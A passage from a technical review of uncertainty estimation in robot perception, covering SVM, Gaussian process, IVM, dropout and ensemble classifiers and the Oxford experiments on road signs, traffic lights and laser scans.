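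With more than two classes there are several boundaries, so there is no single margin. Joshi, Porikli and Papanikolopoulos (2009), in *Multi-Class Active Learning for Image Classification*, proposed the best-versus-second-best score, the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Inputs with a small gap are worth labelling. They argued that entropy can mislead when there are many classes. In their ten-class example, which uses unnormalised entropies, one input had two nearly equal leading classes and an entropy of 1.34. Another had a clear leader but an entropy of 1.69, because the rest of its probability was spread over unlikely classes. Entropy would select the second input for labelling, although it is harder to choose a class for the first.

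With two classes, the best-versus-second-best score selects the inputs closest to the SVM's boundary, if Platt's sigmoid gives a probability of 0.5 there. It also takes little computation. Joshi and colleagues ran 20 rounds of selection from a pool of 5,000 examples in ten classes, including all retraining, in about 22 seconds on a single 1.87 GHz processor core. At the start, with as few as two labelled examples in a problem with 100 classes, the probabilities were unreliable and the method did only about as well as random selection.

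### One boundary among many

An SVM picks one boundary from the version space and makes every prediction with it. Grimmett and colleagues wrote this as an approximation:

$$p(y \mid X, Y, x) \approx p(y \mid \tilde{m}, x)$$

The left side is the probability of class *y* given the training inputs *X* and labels *Y*. The right side replaces *X* and *Y* with the single chosen model, *m̃*. This discards any uncertainty about whether *m̃* was the right choice, and fitting a sigmoid to the model's scores afterwards does not restore it.

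A small example shows how much can be lost. Suppose the training data are two points in a plane, with class A at (−1, 0) and class B at (1, 0). The SVM's boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. Every other line through the midpoint, except the horizontal one, also separates the points.

A new input at (1, 10) is as far from the SVM's line as the training point at (1, 0), so both get the same confidence. But if all angles are equally likely, only 53% of the separating lines through the midpoint put the new input in class B. An input at (10, 100) gets a score ten times higher, although the share of lines that put it in class B is still 53%. The score depends only on distance from the chosen line, so moving an input parallel to the line doesn't change it. With 200 features, as in the Oxford detectors, an input can move in 199 independent directions without changing a linear SVM's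 score.

LogitBoost has the same limitation, even though it combines many trees. Each tree corrects the combined score of the earlier trees and is not an alternative explanation of the data, so disagreement among the trees does not measure uncertainty about the final decision boundary.

### Confidence far from the training data

The formulas also determine what happens to confidence as an input moves away from the training data. With a linear kernel, *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) = *x*ᵢ · *x* + *c*, the SVM's sum reduces to a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant. If *t* multiplies the input, the score becomes

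$$f(tx) = t\,(w \cdot x) + b', \qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$$

where *b*′ collects the constants. Unless *w* · *x* is exactly zero, the score grows without limit as *t* increases, and Platt's sigmoid takes the probability to 0 or 1. With *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, a score of 5 already gives 0.99995. Blair, Thompson and Robertson, in *Identifying Anomalous Objects in SAS Imagery Using Uncertainty*, a study of sonar images, likewise linked SVMs' extreme overconfidence to their habit of giving more confident outputs farther from the boundary.

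The radial basis function (RBF) kernel behaves differently:

$$k(x_i, x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i - x\|^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The length scale *l* controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a distance of 5*l* the kernel's value is about 0.000004. Far from all the support vectors, every term in the sum vanishes and only the bias remains, so

$$f(x) \to b, \qquad p(y = 1 \mid x) \to \frac{1}{1 + \exp(Ab + B)}$$

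All distant inputs get the same probability. It would be 0.5 if *Ab* + *B* were zero, but training doesn't require that. With *A* = −2, *B* = 0 and a bias of 1.4, every distant input would have a 0.94 probability of belonging to class 1. A limit on uncertainty would then either accept or reject all of them.

The scores of boosted trees also level off. Once a feature passes its last threshold, increasing it further doesn't change the score. If training produced a high-confidence score for that outermost region, every input in the region gets that score, however far it is from the training data.

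When Grimmett and colleagues tested the RBF SVM and LogitBoost on unseen signs, both produced a narrow spread of entropies. They attributed this to class probabilities changing only gradually far from the decision boundary, so that inputs there have similar probabilities. This explanation does not separate the effect of a flat probability curve from that of closely spaced scores. LogitBoost's entropies were close to 0, where its probability curve is nearly flat, so even quite different scores would give similar entropies. The RBF SVM's entropies were mostly around 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.94. Platt's sigmoid still has about a fifth of its maximum slope there, so the scores themselves must have been close together, as they would be if the kernel terms had nearly vanished.

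This is an inference from the formulas, and it depends on how the length scale compared with the distances between signs. The Oxford features were correlations, which lie between −1 and 1, so no image could be arbitrarily far from the training data.

### The same problem in ReLU networks

A deep neural network for classification computes one score per class, called a logit, and usually converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

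$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

With two classes, the softmax is a sigmoid of the difference between the logits. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks behave like linear SVMs far from their training data.

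The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and that each logit is a linear function plus a constant within a region. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing factor *t* moves it outward along a straight line. The line cannot return to a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually stay in one of the finitely many regions. There, each logit has the form *t*(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ. The logit of the class with the largest *v*ₖ · *x* exceeds the others by an amount that grows linearly with *t*, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. This holds for almost every input, provided that no two classes have the same linear part in any region.

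Temperature scaling, a common way to reduce overconfidence by dividing all the logits by a constant, only delays this. A reject option does not help either, because the confidence on these inputs is high.

Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random-noise images before a network became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the enlarged values were too high for a real image. But when the researchers brought these values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

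They also proved that RBF networks approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the training data. This differs from the result derived for the RBF SVM because the networks in the theorem have no bias. When their kernel terms vanish, all the logits become zero and the softmax function gives every class the same probability. An SVM still has its bias and the sigmoid's offset *B*, which can leave it confident far from the data.

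As a partial remedy, Hein and colleagues trained networks to be uncertain on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and test error did not rise. Its average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related data set with different classes, stayed at 0.764. The CIFAR-100 result is more relevant to robots because an unseen object in front of a robot is much more like those photographs than like noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 paper that builds on this proof, adds a class that is guaranteed to dominate the original classes far from the training data. This guarantee also does not cover unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

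### Softmax confidence and logit margins as failure scores

Despite these proofs, the highest softmax probability remains the standard score for ranking a deep network's predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that careful evaluations rarely found that more elaborate scores detect errors better. Most errors on familiar kinds of images presumably involve some ambiguity between classes, which softmax probabilities can reflect.

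The main rival is the logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derived conditions under which each score ranks errors as well as any score could. The highest softmax probability does so if it always equals the true chance of being correct. The logit margin also does so if, in addition, almost all the remaining probability belongs to the second class. In that case *p*₂ is close to 1 − *p*₁, and

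$$f_1 - f_2 = \log\frac{p_1}{p_2} \approx \log\frac{p_1}{1 - p_1}$$

which increases with *p*₁. Real networks often violate the first condition, and the logit margin has an advantage when they do. Temperature scaling divides every logit margin by the same constant, so it cannot change their order. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* states that it leaves the softmax ranking unchanged as well, but with three or more classes this is not generally true.

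For example, one image has logits of 2, 0 and −10, and another has 2.5, 0 and 0. Their highest softmax probabilities are 0.88 and 0.86, so the first ranks higher. Halving the temperature doubles the logits and changes these probabilities to 0.982 and 0.987, so the second ranks higher. The logit margin ranks the second higher at every temperature. In Heng and Soh's tests on images and text, the logit margin generally outperformed softmax.

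Other comparisons have no consistent winner. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compared the highest softmax probability, entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities for two networks on two sets of photographs, and each score was best in at least one of the four cases. In the paper's example, an image with class probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has a higher top probability but a smaller gap than one with probabilities of 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22.

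None of these scores uses the overall level of the logits. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same margin, and the same two-class probability of 0.88, as logits of 2 and 0. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) calls the gap between the top two logits "separability" and their average "typicality". In the vision-language models it studies, which match images to written descriptions, typicality indicates how strongly the image matches the descriptions. An image that fits both classes poorly can therefore have the same margin as one that fits both well.

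The margin ignores the overall level of the scores, which can also be an advantage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), on the diagnosis of rare diseases, considers cases in which the scores of all candidate diseases shift by the same amount. The shift changes the top score but not the margin, and it does not make the leading diagnosis any more or less likely than its competitors. But the paper warns that this alone does not make the margin a useful measure of confidence. Testing is needed to determine whether a shared shift is noise or a sign that the case is unfamiliar.

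Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, looked for information that softmax misses. One of their networks describes each image with 768 numbers before computing logits. For each image, small changes to those numbers affect the highest softmax probability along only one direction out of 768, much as a linear SVM responds to only one direction out of 200. The network's direction, unlike the SVM's, varies from image to image.

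Shin and Kim therefore added a distance score. It removes the 512 directions in which correctly classified training images vary most, then uses the remaining directions to measure how far a new image is from training images of the predicted class. Distances that mainly reflected the separation between classes added little, because softmax already contained that information. They combined the distance with softmax and tested the result on altered or unusual images. It ranked errors at least as well as softmax alone in 382 of 385 combinations of network and test condition. The gains were largest where softmax was weak, but they could be very small. Between two versions of the same network, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.42 percentage points for the one with the poorer softmax ranking and by 0.08 for the other.

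## Confidence from averaging over models with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) gives each input a score, as an SVM does, but it treats the score as uncertain. It assigns a probability to every scoring function that its kernel allows, given the training data, and averages their predictions. Grimmett and colleagues wrote this as

$$p(y \mid X, Y, x) \approx p(y \mid \mathcal{M}, x)$$

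where 𝓜 is the whole family of models and takes the place of the single model *m̃* used by an SVM or LogitBoost. If the plausible functions agree about an input, the average is confident. If they disagree, it is closer to even. Statisticians had developed the method well before roboticists compared it with SVMs. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, already averaged over uncertain scores, and also over uncertain settings of the kernel.

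### From a latent function to a probability

The scoring function is called the latent function because the training data contain class labels but no scores. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005) set out the calculation for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*.

A Gaussian process classifier starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over functions before training. Under the prior, the scores **f** at the training inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix *K*. The entries of *K* are *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), so the kernel *k* determines which functions are plausible. Functions that give very different scores to two inputs are improbable if the inputs are very similar under the kernel. When the similarity is zero, one input's score carries no information about the other's. The kernel's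 value for an input paired with itself, called the signal variance, sets how large the scores are likely to be.

A link function turns each score into a probability. Kuss and Rasmussen used Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape much like Platt's sigmoid. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the labels:

$$p(\mathbf{f} \mid X, Y) \propto \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{f} \mid 0, K)\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(y_i f_i)$$

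Each factor Φ(*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ) reduces the weight of functions that give training input *i* a score with the wrong sign. The result is the posterior, the distribution over functions after training.

To classify a new input *x*, the GPC averages twice. It first finds the distribution of the new score *f*\* by averaging over the posterior, and then averages the class probability over that distribution:

$$p(f_* \mid X, Y, x) = \int p(f_* \mid \mathbf{f}, x)\, p(\mathbf{f} \mid X, Y)\, d\mathbf{f}$$

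$$p(y = 1 \mid X, Y, x) = \int \Phi(f_*)\, p(f_* \mid X, Y, x)\, df_*$$

The exact posterior is not Gaussian, and these integrals have no exact formula. In practice the classifier replaces the posterior with a Gaussian of mean **m** and covariance *A*. The new score is then Gaussian too, with mean and variance

$$\mu = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{m}, \qquad \sigma^2 = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top\left(K^{-1} - K^{-1} A K^{-1}\right)\mathbf{k}$$

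where **k** lists the kernel values between *x* and each training input. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, which is also the form of an SVM's score apart from the bias. The variance has no counterpart in an SVM. It equals the signal variance for an input unrelated to the training data and is lower for inputs whose scores the data constrain.

With the Gaussian approximation, the second integral has a simple solution. Φ(*f*\*) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable ε falls below *f*\*, so the integral is the probability that ε − *f*\* is negative. That difference is Gaussian with mean −μ and variance 1 + σ², which gives

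$$p(y = 1 \mid X, Y, x) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

With a mean of 3 and a variance of 0, the probability is Φ(3), or 0.9987, and the normalised entropy is about 0.01. With the same mean and a variance of 8, the denominator is 3, so the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84, and the normalised entropy is about 0.63. A classifier that used only the mean would treat these two inputs identically.

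The difference can change what a car does. Suppose the mean score for "traffic light" is −4, and the car checks for a light whenever the probability of one is above 0.001. With no variance, the probability is about 0.00003, so the car drives on. With a variance of 8, the probability is 0.09, so the car checks.

The variance does not change the predicted label, however. Lawrence, Seeger and Herbrich noted in *Fast Sparse Gaussian Process Methods* that the best decision under this approximation depends only on the sign of the mean (plus any bias). This helps explain how a GPC can have about the same precision and recall as an SVM but differ greatly in confidence.

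Averaging also does not automatically improve error ranking. If the variance σ² were the same for every input, dividing by √(1 + σ²) would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. The ranking improves only if the variance tends to be larger for inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### How the approximation affects confidence

Kuss and Rasmussen compared two ways of choosing the Gaussian. Laplace's method centres it on the posterior's peak and sets its width from the curvature there. Expectation propagation adjusts the Gaussian one training example at a time, so that its mean and variance match those obtained with the example's true factor Φ(*y*ᵢ*f*ᵢ). The Oxford group used expectation propagation for its GPCs.

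The choice of approximation matters because the posterior is lopsided. Kuss and Rasmussen illustrated this with one training example of class +1 and a signal variance of 25. The label makes negative scores improbable but hardly limits positive ones, so the peak stays near zero while most of the probability lies at higher scores. Laplace's method gives a mean score of about 1.9, and expectation propagation gives 3.9. For a new input identical to the training example, the probability of class +1 is 0.77 with Laplace's method and 0.88 with expectation propagation, compared with an exact value of 0.91.

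Kuss and Rasmussen concluded that Laplace's method systematically underestimates the size of the latent scores and makes predictions too cautious. This makes high entropy harder to interpret. A GPC may be uncertain because plausible functions give different predictions, but a crude approximation can also cause the uncertainty, in which case it affects correct predictions as well as mistakes.

The kernel's settings have a similar influence. Practitioners usually choose a GPC's signal variance and length scale by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels after averaging over all functions. Unlike fitting Platt's sigmoid, this requires no held-out data. But if the fitted signal variance is only 1, the variance of a new score cannot exceed 1, and averaging can reduce a mean of 3 only to 3/√2, which still gives a probability of 0.98.

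### Distant inputs and the choice of kernel

As an input moves away from the training data, every entry of **k** approaches zero under the squared exponential (RBF) kernel. The mean therefore returns to 0, the variance returns to the signal variance, and the probability returns to Φ(0), or one half.

The table shows the steps for a GPC with a single training example of class +1 and a signal variance of 8. Expectation propagation gives the mean and variance. The last column shows the probability that the mean would give without averaging.

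| Distance in length scales | Mean | Variance | Probability of class +1 | Probability from the mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 3.47 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 6.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 7.92 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 8.00 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Averaging makes a large difference at short and moderate distances from the data, but almost none at three length scales, where the mean is already near zero. Grimmett and colleagues attributed the GPC's caution far from the data to the growing variance among plausible models. With this kernel, though, the zero prior mean alone would make predictions for very distant inputs uncertain. An RBF SVM with zero bias and zero sigmoid offset would behave the same way there.

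The return to a probability of one half also depends on the classifier having no bias term. Lawrence and colleagues added a bias because they were separating one handwritten digit from the other nine, so their classes were very unequal in size. They set it to Φ⁻¹(*r*), where *r* is the ratio of positive to negative examples. With a ratio of one to nine, the bias is about −1.2. If the signal variance is 8, an input far from the training data then gets a probability of about 0.34. A detector with a similar bias towards background would favour background for any unfamiliar input.

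A linear kernel gives a different result. Each latent function is then a weighted sum of the features, and training leaves a Gaussian distribution over the weights. In the lecture slides of Rasmussen and Wallach, the corresponding formulas for linear regression have a predictive mean proportional to the new input and a variance proportional to its square. The same holds for a classifier with a Gaussian posterior. If an input *x* has mean μ and variance σ², multiplying it by *t* gives

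$$p(y = 1 \mid tx) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\mu}{\sqrt{1+t^2\sigma^2}}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

The mean and the standard deviation grow together, so confidence levels off below 1. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 8, it rises from 0.84 to no more than 0.86, however large *t* becomes. A linear SVM's confidence in the same situation approaches 1. In the example with two training points in a plane, the share of separating lines that agreed on a class likewise depended on direction, not distance.

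The level can still be very high. With a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the limit is 0.9987, so a linear GPC can be almost certain about an input that is extremely far from its training data. This happens in directions where the training data leave little doubt about the weights. The correction to the 2016 paper by Grimmett and colleagues reports that the linear GPC made some very serious misses on one of three data sets. A linear GPC and a squared exponential GPC both average over models, but only the squared exponential GPC becomes fully uncertain far from the data.

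### What distance in feature space misses

A kernel compares feature vectors, so two different objects with the same features get the same mean, variance and confidence. A new road sign with the familiar red border and round shape matches many of the same stored image patches as the signs used in training, so the GPC treats it as similar to them. This apparently happened with the 70 km/h sign.

Grimmett and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, writing that the kernel's opacity called into question "the sanity of using distance in kernel space". They also worried that points close in feature space might not be close in kernel space, but with the two kernels they tested, a smaller distance between feature vectors always means a smaller distance in kernel space. The more serious risk in their experiments was that the features failed to distinguish a new object from a known one.

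Like any two-class probability, the GPC's final output combines ambiguity and unfamiliarity in a single number. An input halfway between two well-sampled classes might have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.1, while one far from both might have the same mean and a variance of 8. Both get a probability of 0.5. Likewise, a mean of 1 with no variance and a mean of 3 with a variance of 8 both give a probability of 0.84.

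A GPC computes the mean and variance separately before combining them, so a robot could use both. It might drive closer when the mean is near zero and the variance is small, and ask for a label when the variance is large. Grimmett and colleagues calculated normalised entropy from the combined probability, which no longer separates the two. Kapoor and colleagues, whose image classifier they cited as related work, had used the posterior variance to choose which examples a person should label.

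### The Informative Vector Machine

The main practical obstacle was the memory and time that a GPC needs. With *n* training points, it has to store an *n* × *n* matrix and perform operations on it that take time proportional to *n*³. Doubling the training set multiplies the storage by four and the time by eight. For 59,000 examples, the matrix has about 3.5 billion entries and takes up 28 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. With *k* classes, the time is proportional to *kn*³, as Paul, Triebel and colleagues noted in *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* for a classifier of laser scans. They used a sparse version that keeps *s* points and takes time proportional to *kns*².

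Lawrence and colleagues had introduced a sparse GPC called the Informative Vector Machine (IVM) in 2002. It builds up an active set, the subset of training points that the classifier keeps. At each step it calculates how much every remaining point would reduce the entropy of the posterior, adds the best one and updates the mean and variance at the others. It stops when the active set reaches a chosen size *d*. The reduction in entropy from adding a point is

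$$\Delta H = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{before}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{after}}}$$

where the variances are those of the latent score at that point before and after its inclusion.

With a signal variance of 8, adding an isolated point reduces the variance there to 3.47 and the entropy by 0.42. A second point in the same place with the same label would reduce the variance only to 2.48 and the entropy by a further 0.17. With the opposite label, it would reduce the variance to 1.31 and the entropy by a further 0.49. The IVM therefore tends to select points that contradict its current model or lie in unexplored regions, and to skip repetitive ones, much as Dima's density method skipped further patches of grass. An SVM's support vectors are also a subset of the training data, but they lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

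The total time is proportional to *nd*² and the memory to *nd*. Lawrence and colleagues tested the IVM on ten tasks, each separating one handwritten digit from the rest. The active sets held between 820 and 2,740 of the 59,000 training images, or 1.4% to 4.6%. The IVM's error rates were close to those of an SVM, and each method was better on some digits. The IVM trained in about 50% to 70% of the time the SVM took.

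They also tested whether the least certain classifications were the most likely to be wrong, a decade before the Oxford experiments. For the digit 9, the hardest of the ten, they rejected growing fractions of the test images, starting with the least certain. They measured the SVM's confidence by an image's distance from the decision boundary, and the IVM's by how far its predicted probability was from one half. The IVM made fewer errors than the SVM at the same rejection rate, though the difference was smaller on the easier digits.

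In *Driven Learning for Driving*, Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues adopted the IVM for robots that learn by asking people for labels. Training an IVM took about 1.5 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for an SVM. Most of that gap probably comes from how each model's settings were chosen. The SVM search covered 144 combinations with ten-fold cross-validation, or 1,440 training runs. IVM training alternated a few times between selecting the active set and adjusting the kernel to increase the marginal likelihood, a procedure that is not guaranteed to converge.

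A sparse classifier discards data, so it might become worse at telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Triebel and colleagues checked this by training IVMs on 550 image windows, with active sets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data. They tested them on 11,000 windows, of which one in eleven contained a traffic light. Larger active sets made the classifier more confident, but very little changed between 60% and 100%, where the IVMs behaved much like a full GPC.

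Even the sparsest IVM, with 110 points, was highly uncertain when it made mistakes. With an entropy limit of 0.5, it accepted about 6,000 correct classifications and fewer than ten wrong ones, but it deferred on almost half of the windows.

Triebel and colleagues thought an introspective classifier should grow more confident as it sees more data. But Grimmett and colleagues reported in 2016 that larger active sets also made IVMs more confident in their mistakes. A small active set leaves more variance everywhere, so at a fixed entropy limit the classifier accepts fewer errors and fewer correct answers. Showing that a small active set separates errors from correct answers better would require comparing the classifiers at the same coverage. The sparsity test also consisted of only one round of training and testing.

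In the 2016 experiments, the IVM often did better than the full squared exponential GPC, although it used only 40% of the training data. Grimmett and colleagues thought the IVM's software had probably found better kernel settings. If so, two implementations of almost the same method can differ in introspective capacity, which makes it harder to attribute differences between classifiers to averaging alone.

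### Averaging in deep networks

A deep network has far too many weights for anyone to average over every plausible setting of them. Gal and Ghahramani's *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2016) offered a cheap substitute. Dropout is a training method that sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each step. Normally the network uses all its units after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, it continues to drop units at random, processes the same input *T* times and averages the results:

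$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid m_t, x)$$

Each *m*ₜ is the network with a different set of units removed. Deep ensembles, introduced in 2017, use the same formula with separately trained networks, each starting from different random weights.

The Oxford group had tested similar averaging in 2016 with a random forest of 500 decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data and features. Grimmett and colleagues described the forest as sampling 500 plausible boundaries and weighting them equally, whereas a GPC weights each function by its probability. The forest's predictions were too uncertain even when they were correct, so averaging can also produce underconfidence.

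Unlike the squared exponential GPC, dropout and ensembles can be overconfident far from the data. The theorem of Hein and colleagues about ReLU networks applies to every member of an ensemble and to every version of a network with units removed, so each becomes almost certain far from the data. The average probability of each class therefore approaches the share of members that predict it. With three members and two classes, the limit can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If all three predict the same class, the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

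Last-layer Bayesian methods average only over the weights of the final layer and keep a single set of weights for the rest of the network. They usually apply Laplace's method to a trained network. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig made the case for them in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020). Far out along a straight line, a ReLU network's last hidden features grow in proportion to distance. The final layer is linear in those features, so, as with the linear GPC, the mean and standard deviation of its score grow together and confidence levels off, possibly close to 1.

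Distance-aware networks replace the final layer. The best known, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), uses an approximate Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel as its output layer. It divides each score by a factor that grows with the score's variance, like the √(1 + σ²) in the GPC's formula. This fails if the earlier layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, so SNGP limits how much each layer can distort distances, which tends to keep distant inputs apart. Distance between images is not the same as difference in meaning, so this only partly addresses the Oxford group's worry about features.

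Deep Deterministic Uncertainty estimates how densely the training data cover each part of the feature space. This brings back a separate check for unfamiliarity, like the one in Chernova and Veloso's robot. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) points out that such methods need little computation because they process each input once, but depend on the geometry of the learned features.

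The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that dropout underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and that the versions of a network it produces are closely related, so they can make the same mistakes. Last-layer Laplace needs no retraining, according to the survey, but it ignores uncertainty about the features and can still be overconfident unless the features are constrained. The survey also reports that SNGP achieves strong calibration with a single pass.

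Ensembles have the best record in the earlier comparisons that *VOLTA* (2026) reviews. They clearly outperformed dropout on unfamiliar inputs, and one comparison found them best at separating uncertainty due to noisy data from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Results were more mixed in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which compared an ensemble of ten networks with one dropout network that learned how often to drop units. Both predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, but the dropout network's uncertainty bands, on average 13.75 mm wide, contained the true result throughout all five test simulations. This may only be because the bands were so wide, and the paper calls them conservative.

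### Ensembles and dropout on robots

Triebel, who co-wrote the original papers, helped extend the Oxford approach to deep networks. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Feng, Durner, Triebel and colleagues, 2022) applied averaging over network weights to object classification and tested the benefits in two robotic applications.

Robots have since used ensembles for more than class labels. In *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025), several networks trained on the same demonstrations each propose a sequence of movements. The robot follows their average, and a large spread among the proposals indicates an unfamiliar situation. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes a similar measure for object detectors. The detector draws a box around the same object in several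 dropout passes, and the area the boxes span is used as a measure of uncertainty about the object's location.

Such a spread can still confuse lack of knowledge with randomness in the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) makes this objection to the usual variance over ensemble predictions. Its safety filter has to steer a robot away from situations that its learned model of the world has never encountered, so it measures how far the members' predicted distributions diverge from one another. For a classifier, a common measure of this kind subtracts the members' average entropy from the entropy of their average prediction:

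$$D = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p_t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p_t)$$

If two members both give a traffic light a probability of 0.5, the average prediction and each member's prediction all have a normalised entropy of 1, so *D* is 0. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is again 0.5, but each member's entropy is only 0.08, so *D* is 0.92. The first case looks like ambiguity and the second like a gap in the training data. An ensemble can therefore distinguish the two cases, which a single class probability cannot, provided that its members' predictions differ on unfamiliar inputs.

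*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) tests whether averaging changes what a robot does. It compares softmax scores from a single network with Monte Carlo dropout and a three-member ensemble, using each to decide whether to act or defer. The classifier was right 63.5% of the time on a data set of first-person video. There, the rank correlation with errors was 0.30 for the ensemble and 0.26 for dropout entropy, which did slightly worse than plain softmax entropy. When the thresholds were set so that dropout and softmax deferred equally often, they led to the same decision at least 97.8% of the time. In another test, where the robot acted on its own in 40% of cases, dropout and three softmax scores gave very similar collision rates.

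These results suggest that, for ordinary mistakes, averaging often improves little on a single network's confidence. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the comparison covers only what the paper calls competent regimes, where the classifier already performs reasonably well. A disagreement on 2% of decisions could also matter a great deal if those decisions included the missed traffic lights.

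The benefits of averaging also have to justify the computing time. *ELLIPSE* (2026), on robot navigation, describes the repeated passes needed by dropout and ensembles as too slow for real-time use. It instead uses a network trained to output its own uncertainty in one pass. The Oxford group moved from the GPC to the IVM to reduce computing time that came mainly from the size of the training set, whereas dropout and ensembles multiply the work for every new image.

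A GPC measures an input's similarity to a few hundred labelled examples that anyone can inspect, but unfamiliarity is harder to define for the newest robots. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) notes that many robots now rely on components trained on internet-scale data, for which it is unclear what would count as outside the training distribution. It argues for identifying uncertainty that is relevant to the robot's task, since a robot may never have learned to handle an object that is common on the internet.

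## Tests on road signs, traffic lights and laser scans

The Oxford group's main evidence that averaging over models improves introspection comes from experiments on laser scans, road signs and traffic lights. For the scans and signs, the researchers trained classifiers on two classes and then tested them on classes they had not seen. Every answer was wrong, so the researchers looked at how confident the classifiers were. For the traffic lights, they studied ordinary mistakes, such as a detector missing a light after training on hundreds of others.

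### Laser scans with four unseen classes

For their 2012 study, Paul and colleagues drove a car slowly around a science park in Oxfordshire. Laser scanners rotating on the car's roof produced point clouds of 100,000 to 150,000 points each. Software joined neighbouring points into a mesh of triangles and grouped the triangles into segments by the direction they faced. It described the shape of each segment with 113 numbers, then compressed these to 10 by principal component analysis. The researchers labelled 1,497 segments from 53 point clouds by hand as building, tree, ground, hedge, car or background.

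They first trained a GPC and an SVM on all six classes, using a squared exponential kernel for both. They measured accuracy with an F-score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Paul and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall. In one run the GPC had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.64 on cars, for an *F*₀.₅ of 0.82. The more common *F*₁, which weights the two equally and which the group used in its later experiments, would have been 0.74 for the same run.

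With half the segments held out for testing, the GPC and the SVM scored within 0.02 of each other on five of the six classes. On the sixth, background, the SVM scored 0.82 and the GPC 0.75. The GPC model was smaller, keeping 300 training segments compared with the SVM's 411 support vectors. These scores may overstate how well either classifier would do at a new site, because a random split can put parts of the same building or hedge in both the training and the test data.

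Paul and colleagues used the GPC's entropy to decide which labels to accept. With a strict enough entropy limit, the GPC reached 100% precision on ground and still found 93% of it. At the same precision, it found 56% of buildings and 54% of hedges. At 90% precision, it found 60% of cars, but only 27% when trained on a fifth of the data. They did not publish the same precision-recall curves for the SVM, so the results show that the GPC's entropy was useful for deferral, but not that it was more useful than the SVM's.

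To compare the GPC with the SVM on unseen classes, Paul and colleagues trained both on building and ground alone, then tested them on segments of trees, hedges, cars and background. The SVM assigned most of these segments to building or ground with high certainty, while the GPC had higher entropy on most of them. They saw the same pattern with other choices of training classes. They concluded that a robot could use the GPC's uncertainty as evidence that its training data lacked a class, and ask a person to label the uncertain segments.

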